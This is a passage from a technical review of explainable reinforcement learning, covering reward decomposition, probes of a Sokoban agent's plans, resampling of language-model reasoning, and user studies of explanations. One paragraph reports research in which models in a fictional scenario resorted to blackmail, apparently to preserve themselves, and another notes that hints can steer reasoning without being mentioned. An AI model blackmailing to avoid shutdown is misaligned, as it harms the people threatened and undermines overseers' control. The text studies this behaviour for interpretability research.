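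Some explanations are unaffected by shaping. If the designer records potential-based hints as a separate kind of reward, they add $-\Phi(s)$ to every action's Q-value, so their bar in a contrast is zero. In Lunar Lander, the hints about speed and distance had large bars, so either they were not potential-based or the estimates were wrong. Forecasts of events are safer still, because the chance that the drone reaches the chest in four steps is the same with or without shaping. A user who asks "when?" should therefore get a forecast of events wherever possible.

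State values are more fragile under reward shaping. If the potential of each state equals its value under the agent's policy, the shaped value is zero in every state, so a saliency map of it would be blank.

### A forecast or a plan

A forecast can be accurate without being anything the agent uses, as with CrystalBox and temporal policy decomposition. To find out whether an agent itself represents what it is going to do, one has to look inside its network. (Yau and colleagues' proof that values alone can't reveal an agent's intended outcome doesn't rule this out, because a network contains far more than its values.)

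Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent has no explicit model of the game and no built-in search. Its network has a memory laid out like the 8-by-8 board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, and updates this memory three times before every move.

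Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan might consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can be "never". They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these facts from the 32 numbers. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information.

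The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the agent seemed to plan an obvious but blocked route first, then replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate with each of the 15 extra updates. During training, the plans became readable at about the same time as the agent began to solve more puzzles when it waited first.

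These results could also occur if the arrows had no effect on the agent's moves, so the researchers tested for an effect by changing the plan. They built puzzles with a short and a long solution, added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and added an arrow pointing to the long one. They counted a trial as a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

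| Layer changed | Long walk: probe's pattern | Long walk: random | Long push: probe's pattern | Long push: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map or an accurate forecast, because changing the representation changed the behaviour in the predicted direction. But the random patterns also worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely. The researchers also renewed the "never" marks at every step, and an agent that merely treated those squares as blocked would also take the longer route. In the examples they show, however, the decoded plan switched to the longer route as well.

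The plan they found is spatial. It gives the direction in which a box will leave a square, but not how many moves that will take or how much reward the agent expects. Finding this plan also doesn't show that other agents plan. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

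### Language models trained without a critic

Reinforcement learning now also trains language models to reason in writing before they answer. The state is the text so far, an action adds to it, and the reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Many of these models have no critic. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes the popular method GRPO as a variant of an older method, PPO, with the critic removed. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer $i$ gets the score

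$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer gets the same score, whether it belongs to the decisive idea or to an unhelpful digression. There is no learned value estimate for a half-finished answer, so an explanation cannot split one by kind of reward or by time.

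Critics may return to language-model training. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, found that ordinary critics for language models barely became more accurate as they grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their own critic, which reasons in writing before it rates the chance of success from 0 to 10, was more accurate, and models trained with it kept improving after those trained with the alternatives had levelled off. Such a critic would still be a separate network from the one that writes the answer. A list of expected rewards would also explain little, because the only reward comes at the end, as in chess.

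#### Resampling from a chosen point

Without a critic, one can estimate the value of a partial answer by letting the model finish it many times. These completions are called rollouts, and language models suit them unusually well. In a maths problem, the next state is the old text plus the new words, so rollouts don't need an environment model, which could introduce errors.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this to find the sentences that matter most in a model's reasoning. They chose ten maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For every sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence $T$ in its place. They discarded cases where $T$ meant much the same as $S$, and compared the final answers:

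$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid T\not\approx S)\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer}\mid S)\,\big]$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the answers. In effect, the sentence is the fact, and whatever else the model might have written is the foil.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The model began with five digits of four bits each, which gives 20, and its chance of success was falling. In sentence 13, it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. Earlier studies interrupted the model and made it answer at once, which misses the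 importance of sentence 13 because the calculation it leads to hasn't happened yet.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. An average solution had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence takes roughly 30 million tokens. Bogdan and colleagues also tried a method that needs less compute. It blocks the network's attention to one sentence and measures the effect on later ones. Its results correlated only weakly with resampling (0.20). *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that these scores did not significantly beat choosing the nearest steps when predicting which steps in a text build on which.

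#### Sentences that come back

After someone removes an idea from a model's text, the model may write it again a few lines later, which makes the idea look unimportant. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the original with continuations in which the idea never returns. The paper tests this method on a fictional scenario in which four models resorted to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. The models wrote sentences about their own survival, but these were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

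An explanation based on the survival sentences would therefore have given a reason that had little influence on the decision. But the result applies only to the written sentences, and a model might have such a motive without writing it down. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model hints towards wrong answers, which gradually pushed its reasoning towards those answers even when it never mentioned the hints.

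They also found that handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning had much less effect than sentences with the same meaning that the model had written in the same place. A user's chosen foil may therefore have little effect if the model would never have written it.

#### Measuring steps by their value

The divergence used in *Thought Anchors* has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. It can also be large when a sentence only replaces one wrong answer with another. For these reasons, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, return to the quantities of reinforcement learning and define the importance of a step as its advantage:

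$$A(s,a)=q_\pi(s,a)-v_\pi(s)$$

Here $v_\pi(s)$ is the share of continuations from the text so far that reach the model's original answer, and $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same share after step $a$ is added. Each is estimated from 50 continuations. When the true share is one half, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.10, as large as the smallest effect the method is meant to detect. The method therefore pools neighbouring steps and searches for places where the share jumps and stays at its new level.

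Few steps matter by this measure. When a small model answered maths problems without its extended "thinking" mode, about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than 0.1, and the share was lower with the mode on. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. Nothing changed the first time, but the second time it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the probability of its final answer rose from 52% to 94%.

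A step can be necessary even if its advantage is low. If the model would almost certainly have done the same calculation anyway, writing it down adds almost nothing to the probability of the answer, even though the answer depends on it. The foil is again the model's own usual behaviour. Finding out what would happen without the calculation requires stopping the model from redoing it later, as Macar and colleagues did.

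Du and colleagues then asked whether a reader could find the important steps from the text alone. Language models used as judges were poor at this. Models trained for the task did better on wrong answers, where 55 to 60% of the steps they flagged most strongly mattered, compared with only 8 to 16% on correct answers. Their success on wrong answers may be partly because the decisive step there is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

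Resampling can also show when a model settled on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked this with less computation by reading the model's probabilities for possible answers at the end of each reasoning step. The model usually switched abruptly from temporary guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before it stopped reasoning. The later steps left the answer's probability unchanged. Probes could detect this point from the network's internal activity, and stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

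## Tests with people

An accurate explanation of an agent can still teach its reader nothing. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to ask people questions with known answers about the agent. Few researchers do this, and *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers, of which only 16 included a user study.

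### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson and colleagues built their own strategy game because commercial ones allow so many actions that participants notice different decisions. At each decision, their agent has to attack the object in one of four quadrants. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its allies. The researchers recorded six kinds of reward, such as "enemy fort destroyed", so that they could split the agent's Q-values into bars, one for each kind.

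The 124 participants had never taken a course in AI, and none was majoring in computer science. One group saw only the game and the score, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before they saw the attack and any explanation, so the predictions tested what they had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly on four basic ideas.

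Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Participants who saw reward bars, with or without maps, did better as a group than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

The researchers report no test of whether both together work better than the bars alone, so the results don't show that people need both. They assigned whole lab sessions to groups but analyzed participants as independent, so the p-values may be somewhat too low.

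The descriptions also differed in what people had noticed:

| Idea in the description | People who mentioned it | How many of them had seen the explanation named |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises its score | 46 | 36 (reward bars) |
| It considers future rounds | 13 | 9 (reward bars) |
| It is too afraid of hurting allies | 8 | 8 (reward bars) |
| It behaves differently when close to death | 15 | 10 (saliency maps) |

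About half of the participants saw each kind of explanation. If explanations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 9 of 13 or 10 of 15 in that direction would still occur about one time in seven. Eight out of eight would occur only about one time in 250. (The researchers picked these four ideas out of 18 because they differed between groups, which makes a striking split somewhat less surprising.)

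The exaggerated fear was a real fault in the agent's estimates. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random in order to explore, and some of its random attacks hit allies. Its learning method, SARSA, estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including the random actions, so even the Q-values for attacking enemies contained large penalties for future accidents. After training, the random actions and the accidents stopped, but the penalties stayed in the estimates. Nobody could have seen the fault from the agent's behaviour, because it never attacked an ally unless it had no other option. Even among the people who saw the bars, only about one in eight mentioned it.

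#### Predicting the next move

No group was consistently better at predicting the agent's attacks, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people given no explanation predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing. At one of these, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. They seem to have missed how much the agent's own health mattered, which the saliency maps showed.

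At another decision, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving an ally. Only 19 people predicted this, and 13 of them had seen reward bars.

At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these decisions, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. People with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. Seeing both added more time than the maps alone and the bars alone added in total, and this group hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

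### Naming an agent's preferences

Reward bars are meant to show an agent's priorities, so predicting single moves may be the wrong test for them. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to compare two kinds of reward at a time and decide which the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. One of their driving agents earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. After exclusions, 127 people judged driving agents and 159 judged Pac-Man agents.

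Some participants saw moments that HIGHLIGHTS had picked as important, and others saw randomly chosen moments. In each group, some saw short videos without bars and the rest saw still pictures with bars. Participants who saw bars gave more correct answers in both environments. Showing important moments helped only in Pac-Man, and only without bars.

Septon and colleagues suspect that the bars suited the task too well. In Pac-Man, they determined each agent's true preferences partly from its Q-values, which the bars also show, so the study partly tested whether people can read a bar chart. They also trained the agents with HRA, whose parts don't all describe the same policy, so a bar can include rewards that the agent will never collect.

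Amitai and colleagues used a similar task to compare reward bars with COViz, which shows the agent's actual path beside the path after its second-best action. Each of the 115 people in their first study saw one of three formats, while the 49 people in the second study each saw all three.

| What people saw | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video clips without an explanation | 31% | Not tested |
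| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination was significantly better than either explanation alone. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, after they had practised, but the first study didn't have this problem and gave nearly the same result. The two formats plausibly complement each other because the bars show how much reward the agent expects and the paths show what it would do to get it. The gain was largest for an agent that liked changing lanes most and the right-hand lane second, two preferences that are hard to tell apart by watching the agent.

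The paper describes all these explanations as better than guessing. But its sample question offers two answers, and with two answers guessing would score 50%, which only the combination would beat. The claim makes sense if participants could also answer "indifferent", as in the earlier study, because guessing would then score lower.

More information helped here, although it sometimes hurt in the strategy game. One likely reason for the difference is that these participants could go back to the explanations while they answered.

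Huber and colleagues found that their counterfactual images, which show altered situations, helped people recognise which strategies different Pac-Man agents pursued.

### Videos of similar past decisions

A video can show an agent's likely future without a simulator, because the agent has often been in similar situations before. Towers keeps a long recording of the agent's observations and actions. When a user asks about a new observation $\hat o$, a program looks for the most similar one in the recording and plays what happened next. It measures similarity between compressed versions of the agent's internal activity, produced by an encoder $E$:

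$$i^*=\arg\min_i\lVert E(o_i)-E(\hat o)\rVert$$

The video then shows steps $i^*$ to $i^*+n$. To show a second possible future, the program excludes everything within $n$ steps of the first match and searches again. An early version used two five-second videos.

The method needs no retraining and no named features, and it shows real behaviour. But the matched recording may differ from the present situation in a detail that matters. If a ghost is one square closer now, for example, the agent may turn the other way. The video also gives no foil, and the viewer has to infer the reason for the agent's choice.

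Towers developed two variants. One divides the recording into "skills", repeated sequences of actions with a common purpose, and plays another example of the skill the agent seems to be using. The other adds a person's written description of the skill.

### Naming an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested the simplest version of these videos against three other formats. They trained four Ms Pacman agents, each with its own reward:

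- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
- **Survive:** 0.5 points for every step alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 points for every step alive, so that the agent does best by dying quickly.

The 100 participants saw a game position with an explanation and had to name the agent's goal. They answered four questions for each format. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

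People answered correctly 53.0% of the time with the videos, 34.9% with a plot of the agent's next 40 expected rewards and a one-sentence summary by GPT-4o, and 28.7% with a written description of the agent's next action. With a SARFA saliency map, which marks what matters to the chosen action compared with the others, they answered correctly 22.5% of the time. With 400 answers per format, that is consistent with guessing.

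#### Where the reward summaries got their lead

Towers also reports how often people chose each goal, which gives the following shares of correct answers:

| Format | Eat dots | Eat pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | First three goals together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos of similar decisions | 41% | 69% | 58% | 45% | 56% |
| Summaries of expected rewards | 31% | 32% | 26% | 50% | 30% |
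| Description of the next action | 25% | 18% | 46% | 26% | 30% |
| SARFA saliency map | 26% | 21% | 27% | 16% | 25% |

If the goal "lose a life" is excluded, the reward summaries are no better than a description of the next action. "Lose a life" is the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the sign alone, but they still missed it half the time.

When the rewards were positive, people mistakenly chose "lose a life" in only 24 of 299 answers. Of the other 275 answers, 89 (32%) were correct, about the rate expected from guessing among three goals. People could tell from the summaries whether the agent expected gains or losses, but they apparently learned nothing else from them.

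The plots should have contained enough information to tell all four goals apart. An agent that eats dots gets a point every two or three steps, while one that hunts pills and ghosts gets a point every 20 to 30 steps. An agent that survives gets 0.5 at every step, which would appear as a flat line. But people mistook "survive" for "eat dots" more often than they identified it correctly, and several said this format was hard to interpret. The poor result may come from the presentation, and it doesn't show that a list of expected rewards would be useless to someone trained to read it.

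Towers had hoped that sentences would remove the need for such training. The simplest prompt gave GPT-4o only the list of numbers. A second also explained what earns a reward in the game, and a third added a picture of the screen. Explaining the rewards let GPT-4o write about eating dots instead of receiving points, but the picture changed the summaries very little.

The next-action description scored high for "survive" for a different reason. People chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers with this format, whatever the agent's goal was. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe that an agent is trying to stay alive.

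#### Confidence

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They were "confident" or "very confident" in 859 of the 1,600 answers, but only about 38% of these were correct, compared with 35% of all answers.

People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. For the next-action description, "very confident" answers were correct only 21% of the time. For the saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 answers, and 24% of those answers were right. An engineer who used such a map to check an agent could form a false belief about it without realizing.

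#### Was the comparison fair?

The four formats differ in how much play they show as well as in content. A video shows several seconds of play, while a saliency map shows one frame. Participants complained that the still maps gave no sense of movement. SARFA was designed to explain one action, and the same action can serve several goals. In nearly half of the 20 positions, at least two of the agents had the same best action. A low score at naming goals therefore doesn't show that SARFA fails to explain single actions. It had done well when Puri and colleagues tested it on chess puzzles, where people needed to find a single good move.

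The test also favoured videos. The researchers chose goals that lead to visibly different behaviour, so a clip of the agent playing might be enough to recognise them. A fifth group that watched randomly chosen clips of the same agent would have shown whether the search for similar decisions adds anything. Without that group, the study is good evidence that watching an agent helps people recognise its goal, but weaker evidence that searching for similar decisions is a useful way to choose the clips.

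The researchers developed the two formats that did best, and they list several weaknesses in their study. Each person answered only four questions per format, there were no attention checks after the start, and some participants did not understand the explanations or the task.

### Describing a policy by its differences

Unlike these experiments, the study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) isolated the effect of contrast by describing the same policy with and without a contrast.

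The agent moves through a maze of 20 by 20 squares. A complete explanation is a decision tree that gives an action for every state. For the contrastive version, participants first memorised the rule of another player, Alice, who goes up in the lower half of the maze, goes down in the upper half, and stays put if the way is blocked. The contrastive tree gives an action only where the agent differs from Alice, and is marked "same as Alice" elsewhere.

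Participants saw a marked square and a tree, and predicted the agent's move. The researchers compared small trees (four or five end points) with large ones (nine or ten) in all four combinations. They excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who are fairly comfortable with such diagrams. They mainly compared response times, because they told participants to put accuracy before speed and expected most answers to be right.

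| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Rated difficulty | Correct, complete | Correct, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No clear difference | Complete easier | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete faster | Complete easier | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete faster | No clear difference | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No clear difference | No clear difference | 84% | 92% |

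None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but with 51 people the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The contrastive trees did not do significantly better on any measure, even when they were half the size.

The most likely reason is that a person who reaches "same as Alice" still has to recall Alice's rule and apply it to the square. Keeping the rule in mind while reading a tree takes effort, and a smaller tree may save only enough effort to make up for this. Forgetting the rule was not the main problem, since 98% of participants answered a question about it correctly halfway through.

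The task also made contrast unlikely to help. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks for an explanation already expects the foil and wants to know why something else happened. These participants had learned Alice's rule a few minutes earlier and had no reason to expect the agent to follow it. They also had to predict what the agent would do, which a complete tree shows directly. Neither kind of tree gives a reason for any action, so the study provides little evidence about explanations that contrast expected rewards or consequences.

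Narayanan and colleagues point out that their complete trees all fitted on a screen. A policy with hundreds of rules would be hard to read in full, so a short list of exceptions to a familiar procedure could be much more useful. For example, a nurse who knows the standard treatment might need to learn only where the agent departs from it.

### Liking an explanation and understanding an agent

Many studies ask people which explanation they like or how well they think they understand it. Van der Waa and colleagues did this in their pilot survey, where 82 participants saw pairs of sample explanations and chose the one that helped them more. Participants preferred explanations of the whole policy and tended to favour those with plenty of information. They did not have to use the explanations for anything, so the survey measured only what they liked. The example was also so simple that the next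 action was usually obvious, which may be why explanations of a single action seemed trivial.

An early survey by Towers has the same limit. Twenty-six students compared the three kinds of video with two kinds of saliency map, and preferred the videos 83% of the time. (The percentages for individual pairs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that few people judged each pair.) They rated the videos of "skills" 3.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for the maps. Viewers evidently liked these videos even though Towers found that most of the skills the program had identified in Breakout had no characteristic sequence of actions, and that they ranged in length from one action to several hundred.

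In studies that measured both, how much people liked an explanation often did not match how well they understood. In the second COViz study, people answered best with the combined explanation, but 53% ranked it last of the three. In the first COViz study, the group without any explanation had the fewest correct answers and the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. Septon and colleagues found that reward bars improved people's answers but did not make them more satisfied or more confident than videos did. The counterfactual images of Huber and colleagues also helped people, but those people were not satisfied with them.

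In the study of goals, people rated their understanding at 3.56 out of 5 for the videos and 3.50 for the next-action description, although they were right almost twice as often with the videos. They gave the reward summaries the lowest rating, 3.01.

Ratings are still useful because people may refuse to work with an explanation they find confusing, even if it would help them. One participant in the COViz study called the combination "too confusing for me". Amitai and colleagues suggest showing the parts one after another and letting users decide how much to see.

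### Measuring what people can do

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should test whether an explanation changes what people can do. They propose measures for finding faults in an agent and for working with one.

| Purpose | Measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Predict the agent's next action or actions | Easy to guess, and says little about long-term plans |
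| Finding faults | Pick the agent's goal from a list | Needs several agents trained with different rewards |
| Finding faults | Predict its next sub-goal | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Finding faults | Pick a change to the situation that would alter its action | Checking that a change is the smallest one takes a lot of computation |
| Working together | Score on a shared task | A team can do well without any explanation |
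| Working together | How often partners get in each other's way | Hard to measure |
| Both | Time taken | Varies a great deal for other reasons |

The choice of measure affects which explanations a study can test, because some explanations reveal the answer. A description of the next action does this if people have to predict that action, as does a counterfactual explanation if they have to say what would change the agent's choice. Reward bars come close to revealing the answer when people have to rank an agent's preferences.

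Gyevnar and Towers also advise including a group that gets no explanation. People can often guess what an agent will do from the game alone, as the strategy game study showed, and without such a group researchers would credit the explanation for those guesses. A plain description of the next action can serve the same purpose, as it did in the study of goals.

None of the proposed measures tests whether people can predict when something will happen, although forecasts of rewards or events are supposed to show this. Researchers could show people a taxi and a forecast, ask how many steps the taxi will need to reach its passenger, and compare the answers with many simulated runs. For forecasts of uncertain events, people could estimate the probability that the taxi will arrive by a deadline. The reward summaries did poorly when people had to name a goal, but that task doesn't measure how well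 people could use them to judge timing.

Two papers from 2026 use measures of this general kind. In *ReShap* (2026), people see states from Atari games together with a readable version of the agent's policy, and predict which action the agent would take. They also watch paired clips of the original and readable policies and rate how much they trust each one. Only the first task has a correct answer. People can trust a bad agent, so the trust ratings would need to be compared with how well each policy plays.

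*CausalXRL* (2026) tests experts on a strategy game. In one question, the enemy is building heavy units, and the expert has to choose the agent's plan from eight options, such as building a barracks and then more ranged units. One group sees the current state and can go back to earlier ones. The other sees a causal model of the current situation but cannot go back. The missing history could explain why the second group did worse, if it did, or hide part of the causal model's benefit if that group did better.
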